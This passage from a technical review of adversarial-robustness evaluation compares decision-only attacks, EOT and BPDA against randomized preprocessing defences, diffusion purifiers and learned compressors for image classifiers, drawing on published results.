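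Making each query three times and taking the majority answer helped HopSkipJump but not the Boundary Attack. If a single query is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The Boundary Attack made roughly 27,500 proposals, so it could still have had about 200 wrong majorities, and wrongly accepting one proposal can be enough to disrupt the attack.

### What repetition costs

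The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the more common label appears. If it appears 90% of the time, a majority vote over three queries identifies it with about 97% confidence. If it appears 60% of the time, 95% confidence takes about 65 queries. When the two labels are almost equally common, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly

2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where p is the share of the more common label. At 51%, this is about 6,800 queries for a single point.

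In the two-pixel example, five queries are enough at a distance of 0.05 from the original. At 0.09, about 105 are needed, and at 0.099, more than 10,000. The number needed rises most steeply close to the boundary, where decision-only attacks make most of their queries.

Even with 97% confidence at each step, a binary search of 26 steps has only about a 48% chance of making no mistake. Nine queries per step would raise this to 98% if the more common label still appeared 90% of the time, but it appears less often as the search approaches the boundary. Any fixed number of queries per step will therefore be more than needed far from the boundary and too few close to it.

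### How PopSkipJump adapts to the noise

PopSkipJump follows the same outline as HopSkipJump but adjusts its queries to the noise it encounters. Its binary search assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z))

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, and ε is the share of misleading labels far from the boundary. The attack starts by treating all values of z, s and ε on a grid as equally likely. It queries the point whose label should reveal most about them, updates their probabilities, and repeats. A misleading label shifts the estimated boundary but doesn't rule out any part of the line.

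The attack then uses the estimated noise to decide how many probes it needs to find the normal. For an image with n values and B probes, the expected cosine between the estimated and true normal is about

1 / √(1 + (n − 1)/(Bα²))

where α measures how strongly the labels depend on the side of the boundary a probe lands on. PopSkipJump works out the cosine C that HopSkipJump would reach without noise, and solves for the number of probes that gives the same cosine with noise:

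B ≈ C²(n − 1) / (α²(1 − C²))

If the boundary is sharp but a fraction ε of the labels on each side is misleading, α is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The attack then needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes, which is 1.23 times as many when ε is 5% and 25 times as many when ε is 40%. The binary search stops when one more search query would save less than one probe.

PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes, about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's for a CIFAR-10 image. HopSkipJump's probes are so short that on a gradual boundary they barely change the probability of each label, so the answers are nearly random. The longer probes made little difference on deterministic networks but a large one under noise. HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Giving HopSkipJump longer probes narrowed the gap considerably, but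 PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

*PopSkipJump* tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of randomness. Two were preprocessors, one adding Gaussian noise to the input and the other randomly cropping and resizing it. The other two were dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and drawing the label at random from the classifier's probabilities. After 32 iterations, the median distance was nearly the same at every noise level, and close to HopSkipJump's distance on the undefended network. The paper concludes that the randomised defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-only attacks.

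The paper plots the results for these defences as curves, and its exact figures are for switched labels. When 10% of labels were misleading, the distance rose by 8%, from 0.60 to 0.65, and the number of queries rose by about a quarter, from 14,270 to 17,931. But at high noise levels the attack may need a million queries per image. The claim is therefore about the distance to the boundary, and a defence can leave the boundary in place while greatly increasing the number of queries needed to find it.

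### Can noise stop an attacker with few queries?

Qin and colleagues (2021) and Byun and colleagues (2022) proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every input to hinder query-based attacks. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works against score-based attacks. Such an attack tries a small change and keeps it if it reduces the correct label's lead over the others. With the defence, the two scores the attack compares are computed with different noise.

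Suppose a change in the two-pixel example lowers the true score by 0.05. The noise in the difference between two queries has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the measured score falls only 56% of the time. The attack would have to average about 135 pairs of queries to get the direction right with 95% confidence.

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) tested the noise defence against PopSkipJump. It allowed 20,000 queries per image and an L2 distance of up to 3 on CIFAR-10. It measured robust accuracy on 100 images that the undefended network classified correctly, and ordinary accuracy on the full test set.

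| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 33% |

In their introduction, Zimmer and colleagues cite the result at a noise level of 0.07, where robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points and ordinary accuracy fell by almost 30. A noise level of 0.05 did better on both measures, raising robust accuracy by 24 points and lowering ordinary accuracy by 13. Above 0.05, the noise itself causes so many errors that robust accuracy falls too.

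Query limits can explain much of the apparent conflict with *PopSkipJump*. If an attack needs up to a million queries to find the boundary through noise, it can fail within 20,000 even though the noise leaves the boundary in place. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service once allowed, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and a million take more than nine hours. Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone with few queries. They add that an attacker may be able to identify the preprocessor and average over its randomness on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

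However, the test by Zimmer and colleagues can't confirm this explanation and is weak evidence about the defence, because their attack, PopSkipJump, often failed even without noise. PopSkipJump is meant to be almost as efficient as HopSkipJump on deterministic networks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.13 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network after 20,000 queries. Yet in Zimmer and colleagues' test, 47% of images survived PopSkipJump at a distance limit of 3. On ImageNet, 97% of images survived on the undefended network with 40,000 queries and a limit of 21. Adding noise there lowered robust accuracy to as little as 91%.

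The sample was also small. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 47% in the noise experiments and 41% in the random cropping experiments, although the classifier and attack were nominally the same. A gain of 13 points is about twice that difference. Repeating the test with a million queries would show how much of the gain comes from the query limit, provided the attack is first shown to work on the undefended network.

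Zimmer and colleagues also propose adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. Ordinary images usually get high confidence, while a binary search must pass through the uncertain region near the boundary. With noise of 0.05 for inputs below 80% confidence, ordinary accuracy was 94% and robust accuracy was 59%. The method keeps most of the ordinary accuracy, but the same doubts about the attack apply.

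### Random cropping and rotation

Random transformations can hinder query attacks in the same way as noise. Ali and colleagues compared random rotation and random cropping with Gaussian noise under Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores. The attack averaged the scores from 10 random draws each time it tested an image and was limited to 100,000 queries in total. Robust accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher with random cropping than with noise on ImageNet, but only 0.9 points higher with random rotation than with noise on CIFAR-10.

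Averaging over 50 draws widened the gap on a ResNet-18 to 4.6 points for rotation and 3.5 for cropping. Ali and colleagues report that Qin and colleagues had suggested that averaging more than 10 draws would make little difference to the noise defence. The wider gap shows that an evaluator should keep increasing the number of draws until the attack stops improving, as with iterations.

It is less clear that cropping helps against an attacker who sees only labels. In Zimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, robust accuracy under PopSkipJump ranged from 23% to 49% depending on the crop size, compared with 41% without cropping. On CIFAR-100, one crop size raised robust accuracy from 17% to 46% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points.

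### Averaging gradients with EOT

An attacker with full access to the pipeline can average over the randomness directly. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient for one draw with the mean over k draws:

(1/k) · Σ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

where t₁, …, t_k are separate draws of the preprocessor. The random error in this mean shrinks with the square root of k, so four times as many draws halve it. If the preprocessor is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA for each draw.

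To use EOT with the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker averages the margin term while leaving the distance term unchanged:

‖δ‖₂² + c · (1/k) · Σ mⱼ(x + δ)

Here mⱼ is the margin term for draw j. With κ = 0, no margin term can fall below zero, so a draw that fools the classifier by a wide margin can't offset one that doesn't fool it. The sum reaches zero only when every draw produces the wrong label. At a distance of 0.1 in the noisy two-pixel example, the average score is already zero, but the average margin term is still about 0.1. The attack may therefore push the image further than necessary. An evaluator who defines success by average logits should average the logits first and compute one margin term from the result.

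C&W also stores the closest image that has received a wrong label. If it checks only one draw per iteration, it will store images that were mislabelled by chance. In the two-pixel example, it would soon store one almost identical to the original, because the pipeline mislabels even the original 2% of the time. The evaluator should test each candidate on many draws, then test the final image on new ones, since the search may have selected an image that did unusually well on the old ones.

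With nine values of c, 10,000 iterations each and 30 draws per iteration, C&W needs 2.7 million forward and backward passes per image. Athalye and colleagues used a similar attack that needed less computation against the defence that randomly switches off units. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, they used Adam to reduce the difference between two logits, with 500 steps and 10 draws per step. This was a fixed-budget attack, so it didn't measure the smallest perturbation.

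### Many random defences are not random enough

EOT is often unnecessary. Gao and colleagues repeated several published attacks with only one random draw per step, adjusting the step size or number of steps where needed. One target was the defence by Xie and colleagues, which randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros to 331 × 331 pixels. Athalye and colleagues had already broken this defence with EOT. The table counts gradient computations per image.

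| Defence | Computations with EOT | Success | Computations without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Randomly switching off units | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new draw. Suppose a preprocessor swaps the example's two pixels half the time. The score falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4) for one draw and (−4, −3) for the other. These directions differ by only 16 degrees, so a step that helps against one draw also helps against the other.

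EOT helps more when gradients vary widely between draws. Gao and colleagues tested ImageNet networks with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was half the brightness range. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, a targeted PGD attack succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps with 10 draws each, and 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw each.

Some defenders have responded by adding more randomness. BaRT draws from 25 kinds of transformation and also randomises the settings of each. Gao and colleagues report that it remained unbroken for three years, until a complicated attack by Sitawarin and colleagues in 2022 that averaged logits over several draws. They also found that BaRT doesn't always get stronger with more transformations. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to use it.

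### The trade-off between accuracy and randomness

Heavy randomness causes errors on ordinary images, so defenders often retrain the classifier on transformed images or take a majority vote. Gao and colleagues argue that these fixes also remove the protection. If the classifier gave the same label for every draw of the preprocessor, the randomness would have no effect on an attack.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The preprocessor adds noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. They define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column of the table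 instead gives the share of all inputs that stay correct, which is how the rest of this report defines robust accuracy.

| Stage | Correct without an attack | Of these, still correct under attack | Of all inputs, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier adjusted to the noise | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

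By Gao and colleagues' measure, the noise helps until the defender recovers the lost accuracy. But at a perturbation size of 1, robust accuracy as a share of all inputs stays the same throughout. Under attack, the noise causes errors on some inputs that would otherwise have been classified correctly, but it prevents errors on an equal share. Their measure rises only because the classifier gets fewer inputs right before the attack. At other perturbation sizes, the two effects don't cancel. Adding noise lowers robust accuracy over all inputs from 69% to 61% at 0.5 and raises it from 31% to 39% at 1.5.

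Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used a version of BaRT with six transformations and ran PGD with EOT and BPDA at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Retraining the classifier on transformed images raised its ordinary accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise instead of BaRT, retraining also made the attack much more successful, especially when the goal was a particular wrong label.

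## Do generative purifiers and learned compressors hold up?

Generative purifiers and learned compressors have turned out weaker than first reported, but the best of them keep some robust accuracy under the strongest attacks tried so far. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy is real, because attacks on these preprocessors, especially diffusion purifiers, can take so much computation that evaluators cut them short.

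### How a diffusion purifier works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier called DiffPure from a diffusion model. It first adds random noise to the image:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments α is about 0.9, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. These models usually represent brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.32 is about 40 of the 256 brightness levels. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most eight levels. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps and passes the result to the classifier.

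More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and then fell as they added noise. They also proved that noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean images. But the proof ignores labels, so it doesn't show that a purified image of a cat will still be classified as a cat. Their upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original is never smaller than the perturbation, so it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

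### How a learned compressor rebuilds an image

A learned compressor uses an encoder network to turn an image into a compact code and a decoder network to rebuild the image from that code. Training balances the length of the code against distortion, the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Some compressors are also trained for realism, meaning that their output should resemble natural images in general. If the code doesn't include the exact texture of some leaves, a decoder trained for high realism fills in a plausible one.

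Räber and colleagues argue that realism helps a defence because the invented detail may obscure the perturbation, and because the classifier receives an image without the unnatural artefacts that can confuse it.

### Why attacks on them cost so much

Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing intermediate results from every denoising step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB of memory, while DiffPure uses 100 steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) also lists vanishing or exploding gradients and randomness as obstacles.

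The computations are also slow. DiffPure took 10.56 seconds to process one CIFAR-10 image on a V100 GPU, 190 times as long as the classifier alone. Lee and Kim's main attack used 200 PGD iterations with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 passes per image. With 30 denoiser calls per pass, one experiment took almost ten days on a faster A100.

Learned compressors are much faster than generative purifiers. Räber and colleagues found that the compressor CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while a purifier by Lee and Kim took over an hour. The compressors they tested are also deterministic, so an attack on them doesn't need to average over random draws.

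### DiffPure's original claim and the re-evaluations

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L∞ perturbations of 8/255, 5.4 percentage points better than the best comparable network trained on adversarial examples without extra data. They used AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method, which saves memory by running the denoising equation backwards and recomputing the intermediate images. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradients inaccurate. They checked it on a problem with a single variable and a known answer, a much easier case than a large network.

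They also measured 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and took this as direct evidence that gradient masking did not affect DiffPure. But the attack may have failed because random purification adds noise to the scores it relies on.

Lee and Kim computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a shortened "surrogate" purifier, which removed the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps. Under the same PGD attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The table compares their lowest results with earlier ones, which came from BPDA for the last three defences.

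| Defence | Dataset | Perturbation size | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Lee and Kim's lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 70.64% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (L2) | 78.58% | 79.45% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 4/255 (L∞) | 40.93% | 38.71% |
| ADP, a related purifier | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
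| DISCO, which re-estimates each pixel's colour | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 47.18% | 0% |

DiffPure's ImageNet result barely changed, but Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD iterations there, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10. The L2 result didn't fall. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 is small, about 2.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly, and DiffPure may really resist most changes of that size. An attack that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation could test this.

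A surrogate that is too coarse weakens the attack. DiffPure's accuracy was 62.93% when the attack used four denoising steps, 50.12% with ten and 46.84% with 20. *ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Its PGD attack reduced a purifier with 100 denoising steps to 45.83% accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 figure.

Lee and Kim also recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack. DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, even with surrogate gradients. Some of the gap between the two attacks' results may come from running AutoAttack for 100 iterations and PGD for 200.

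BPDA with the identity function does badly here because a diffusion purifier changes even clean images a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay much closer to the identity. BPDA can also hide large differences between defences. GDMP steers the purified image towards the original input, and BPDA left 74% to 76% accuracy with or without this guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with standard guidance and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Guidance probably helps the perturbation survive along with the rest of the image.

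### What protects the images that survive?

Some of the remaining protection seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers without the protection of randomness and concluded that purifiers evade effective attack directions by chance and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the response to the clean image. If these findings are right, the protection depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise or average it out.

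A different kind of perturbation can defeat a purifier completely. DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes broad, smooth changes that denoisers tend to leave in place. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure, to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits the perceptual difference between images but not the L2 or L∞ norm, so this result doesn't replace the 46.84% at 8/255. It is still a serious problem for anyone relying on a purifier against real attackers. *TARO* reports that its own purifier was much more robust to DiffBreak, but this result, like DiffPure's first results, comes from the defence's own developers.

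Adding a purifier can weaken a robust classifier. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure helped networks trained on adversarial examples, but Lee and Kim, using stronger gradients, found that it lowered one such network's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 robust ImageNet networks, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Minimal-perturbation attacks on purifiers

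Lee and Kim designed a stronger purifier that cleans each image eight times, using less noise in the early rounds, and combines the predictions from ten such runs. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ perturbation size of 8/255. Its accuracy without an attack was 90.16%. FAB, like DeepFool and FMN, is a minimal-perturbation attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 89.38% |
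| FAB | 89.18% |
| DeepFool | 82.32% |
| FMN | 80.86% |
| PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients | 55.82% |

Lee and Kim describe the first four results as strong robustness, but PGD found adversarial examples within the same limit for many more images, so the other attacks had missed them. A new random draw can also easily restore the correct label of an image just past the decision boundary. The paper doesn't state whether these attacks averaged over draws or used surrogate gradients, so the results are weak evidence of what a well-designed minimal-perturbation attack would find.

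The 55.82% is also an upper bound. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested their purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. Lee and Kim did try six surrogates, but none included more than four of the eight rounds. The strongest used seven denoising steps, while the defence takes 470 per run.

Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Räber and colleagues report no Carlini-Wagner (C&W) or decision-only attacks on diffusion purifiers. Computing time is an obvious obstacle for C&W, since a full run with EOT needs 2.7 million forward passes, which would take about 330 days per image at DiffPure's speed. DDN or FMN would be far more practical. With 200 iterations, 20 draws and a surrogate, either would need about as much compute as Lee and Kim's PGD attack and would give a distance for every image.

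### A small attack on a diffusion purifier

Räber and colleagues attacked a weaker version of Lee and Kim's purifier. It used nine denoising steps, which allowed them to compute the full gradient. They started with 64 correctly classified ImageNet images and ran 100 iterations of PGD with EOT at 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the run. After adjusting for images that the pipeline misclassifies without an attack, they estimated robust accuracy at 19.9%.

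Only 14.1% of the images were never misclassified during the run. Räber and colleagues treat this figure as an estimate of worst-case robustness, but chance errors also lower it, because the attack tests each image 100 times on a randomised pipeline. The figure therefore applies only to an attacker who can resubmit images.

The run used two A100 GPUs for two days, processing 16 images per GPU per day. An earlier attempt used about 2,000 GPU hours to train a U-Net, an image-to-image network, as a substitute for the purifier. That attempt failed at 8/255, where accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. The U-Net probably couldn't reproduce the purifier's highly variable output.

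### Attacks on learned compressors

The main experiments by Räber and colleagues compared JPEG with five learned compressors on ImageNet. They used two classifiers, perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 16/255, and attackers with different knowledge of the defence. CRDR and another compressor, MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting. HiFiC is a high-realism counterpart to Hyperprior, while ELIC and JPEG have only low-realism versions. PGD ran for ten iterations by default. These are the results for ResNet-50 at 8/255:

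| Compressor | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | PGD on the pipeline | BPDA with the identity | BPDA with a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
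| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD on the pipeline hardly affected it, even with 400 iterations, and replacing its gradients with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy. An attack using gradients from the U-Net substitute reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

High-realism CRDR was the most robust compressor in this table, and high-realism MRIC was similar, at 21.98% under PGD. The attack was slightly stronger when it used gradients from the same compressor at a lower realism setting, reducing CRDR to 21.18% and MRIC to 21.10%.

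### Why repeated JPEG compression only looks stronger

Earlier work had suggested that compressing an image many times strengthens the defence. Räber and colleagues used PGD at 8/255 and separately varied the number of JPEG passes in the defence and in the attack's model of the defence.

| JPEG passes in the defence | JPEG passes in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
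| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.14% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.94% |

Robust accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of passes in the attack. The last row has no defence, yet the classifier keeps nearly all of its ordinary accuracy of 80.64% because the attack's gradients are poor.

The likely reason is that recompressing a JPEG image changes it very little. Accuracy on unaltered images was 71.54% after one pass and 69.92% after 50. A single pass therefore approximates the whole defence well, while errors in the approximate gradient can accumulate over 50 passes. An evaluator who copied all 50 passes into the attack would have reported 67.92% accuracy under attack instead of 7.10%.

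Similarly, when Lee and Kim's diffusion defence purified an image five times, an attack that modelled three rounds worked best. When the defence used one or two rounds, the best attack modelled the same number. Evaluators therefore need to try attacks that model different numbers of rounds.

### Ten iterations or 400?

Räber and colleagues also ran PGD for longer against CRDR on 5,000 images. Without an attack, accuracy was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism.

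| PGD iterations | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Ten iterations were far too few, since with more iterations the advantage of high realism at 8/255 shrank from about 16 percentage points to five. The paper also describes CRDR's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion purifiers, based on 35.88% for CRDR and 38.71% for DiffPure at 4/255. But CRDR's figure comes from ten iterations, and running 400 roughly halves it. DiffPure's figure comes from only 20 iterations, so it may also be too high.

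High realism still helped after 400 iterations, especially against small perturbations. At 2/255, accuracy was 36.92% with high realism, 19.60% with low realism and 1.44% with JPEG. Interpolating between the sizes tested gives a median distance for correctly classified images of about 2.7/255 with high realism and 1.7/255 with low realism. A minimal-perturbation attack would measure these distances directly.

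Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism, because the loss was about equally uneven at both realism settings and PGD succeeded on nearly every image at 16/255. But success at that size doesn't show that the gradients were good enough to find smaller perturbations. In the two-pixel rounding example, BPDA would have succeeded with a limit of 0.09 but failed with a limit of 0.075, even though a perturbation of 0.071 was enough. The paper does conclude that CRDR has some gradient masking, because repeated CRDR compression was also easier to attack with fewer passes.

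### Could a decision-only attack settle the question?

A decision-only attack on CRDR could provide useful evidence in a reasonable time. CRDR and the classifier together take about 0.02 seconds per image in batches of 100. At that speed, an evaluator could run 25,000 queries on each of 100 images that survived 400 PGD iterations at 4/255 in about 14 hours. The search could start from adversarial examples that PGD found at 16/255 and reduce their L∞ distance from the original images. If it got many of them below 4/255, that would prove that PGD had missed adversarial examples. If it failed, the result would be inconclusive, since these attacks often need far more queries on ImageNet and, as Sitawarin and colleagues found, compression hinders them.

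The same test takes much longer on a diffusion purifier. At DiffPure's speed, 20,000 queries take 59 hours per image, so testing the 512 images that Nie and colleagues used would take more than three years on one GPU. Random labels could raise the number of queries to a million per image. A purifier with fewer steps would be faster to test. In *ADBM*, with a faster sampling method, reducing the denoising steps from 100 to ten lowered robust accuracy only from 41.21% to 41.02%. If the time per query fell in proportion, 20,000 queries would take about six hours, which is feasible for a few dozen images. That would be enough to show that PGD had missed adversarial examples, but not that the purifier is robust.

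## Which robustness remains when these attacks are added to gradient attacks?

Adding a minimal-perturbation or decision-only attack to a gradient attack can greatly lower measured robust accuracy if the defence masks its gradients. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the drop is usually a few percentage points. Measuring the drop requires running both kinds of attack on the same model in the same study. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, observes that an attack's power depends heavily on its parameters and that papers rarely specify them.

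### HopSkipJump against defended models

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defended MNIST classifiers. One used defensive distillation, which masks gradients. Another used region-based classification, which classifies random points in a cube around the image and takes a majority vote. The third was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples.

| Defence | Distance limit | Queries | HopSkipJump's success |
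|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 0.3 (L∞) | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.3 (L∞) | 50,000 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | 3.0 (L2) | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | 0.3 (L∞) | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | 3.0 (L2) | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | 0.3 (L∞) | 50,000 | 11.0% |

With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as C&W against distillation and about as well as BPDA against region-based classification. A decision-only attack therefore has a large advantage only when the gradient attack is poorly suited to the defence, as FGSM is to distillation.

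On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attack BIM succeeded on 7.4% of images and HopSkipJump on 11.0%. As a share of all test images, robust accuracy was about 91.1% under BIM and 87.6% under HopSkipJump. The paper doesn't report the share of images on which at least one attack succeeded, but it must lie between 11.0% and 18.4%, so robust accuracy under the two attacks together was between 80.3% and 87.6%. Chen and colleagues describe their result as close to the best from attacks with full access, so BIM was probably not the strongest gradient attack available.

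With enough queries, the Boundary Attack matched HopSkipJump under the L2 norm, but it did not work for the L∞ norm. An evaluator who used only the Boundary Attack would have learned very little about this network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations.

Chen and colleagues also attacked the random forest behind a preprocessor that turns every pixel black or white. When the preprocessor turned pixels white above a brightness of 0.1, about 96% of adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a cut-off of 0.5, which is harder to cross, the median distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries. A distance of 3 equals changing about 36 of the 784 pixels by 0.5 each. The Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries, so the measured robustness also depends on which decision-only attack is used.

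### Why the gap depends on the defence

Suppose a defender retrains the two-pixel classifier used earlier so that its score becomes 3a + 4b − 2.5. The score at the original image (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.5 to 1, and the distance to the nearest point on the boundary grows from 0.1 to 0.2. A gradient attack finds this point, and HopSkipJump approaches it using only labels. Adding HopSkipJump to the gradient attack changes the measured robustness almost not at all, because the retraining moved the boundary and left the gradient useful.

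If the defender instead rounds each value to the nearest tenth, an attack with exact gradients fails, but a decision-only attack with a suitable starting image still finds the adversarial example 0.071 away. The two results differ only because the gradient attack fails.

Adversarial training doesn't appear to protect networks by making their decision boundaries hard for an attack to follow. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimated the curvature of decision boundaries in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found that robust classifiers have flatter boundaries than standard ones. HopSkipJump estimates the normal to a boundary more accurately when the boundary is flat, so its estimates should be better on robust classifiers.

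### A comparison on CIFAR-10

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran many attacks on the same defended models. They adapted the gradient attacks to each defence, using BPDA or EOT where needed. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ perturbation size of 8/255. SPSA and NATTACK use only the classifier's scores and could make up to 20,000 queries per image.

| Defence | No attack | BIM | DeepFool | SPSA | NATTACK |
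|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 94.1% | 12.2% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 64.9% | 55.8% |

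NATTACK found adversarial examples against JPEG and ensemble diversity that BIM had missed. It came within one percentage point of BIM on the two adversarially trained networks. DeepFool did better than BIM only against JPEG, by 0.1 points. The paper doesn't combine the attacks image by image, so the lowest robustness figure in each row is an upper bound on the robustness that would remain against all of them together.

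The median distances for JPEG differ much more between attacks than the accuracies do. BIM's median was 0.008 with JPEG and 0.002 without a defence, which suggests that compression made the network four times as hard to fool. NATTACK's median with JPEG was below 0.0005, an eighth of one brightness level. JPEG works on whole brightness levels, so the attack may have used tiny changes that pushed values across a rounding boundary. Ordinary image files can't store such changes, so the distance would be larger on a system that accepts only those files.

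Dong and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack and another decision-only attack, but they report the results only as curves. They found that JPEG and rounding sometimes gave much higher accuracy than no defence under score-based and decision-only attacks. However, they ran the two decision-only attacks at default settings and did not take the preprocessor into account. Sitawarin and colleagues showed how much both choices can inflate the distance an attack finds, so the higher accuracy under these two attacks is weak evidence that the preprocessors help.

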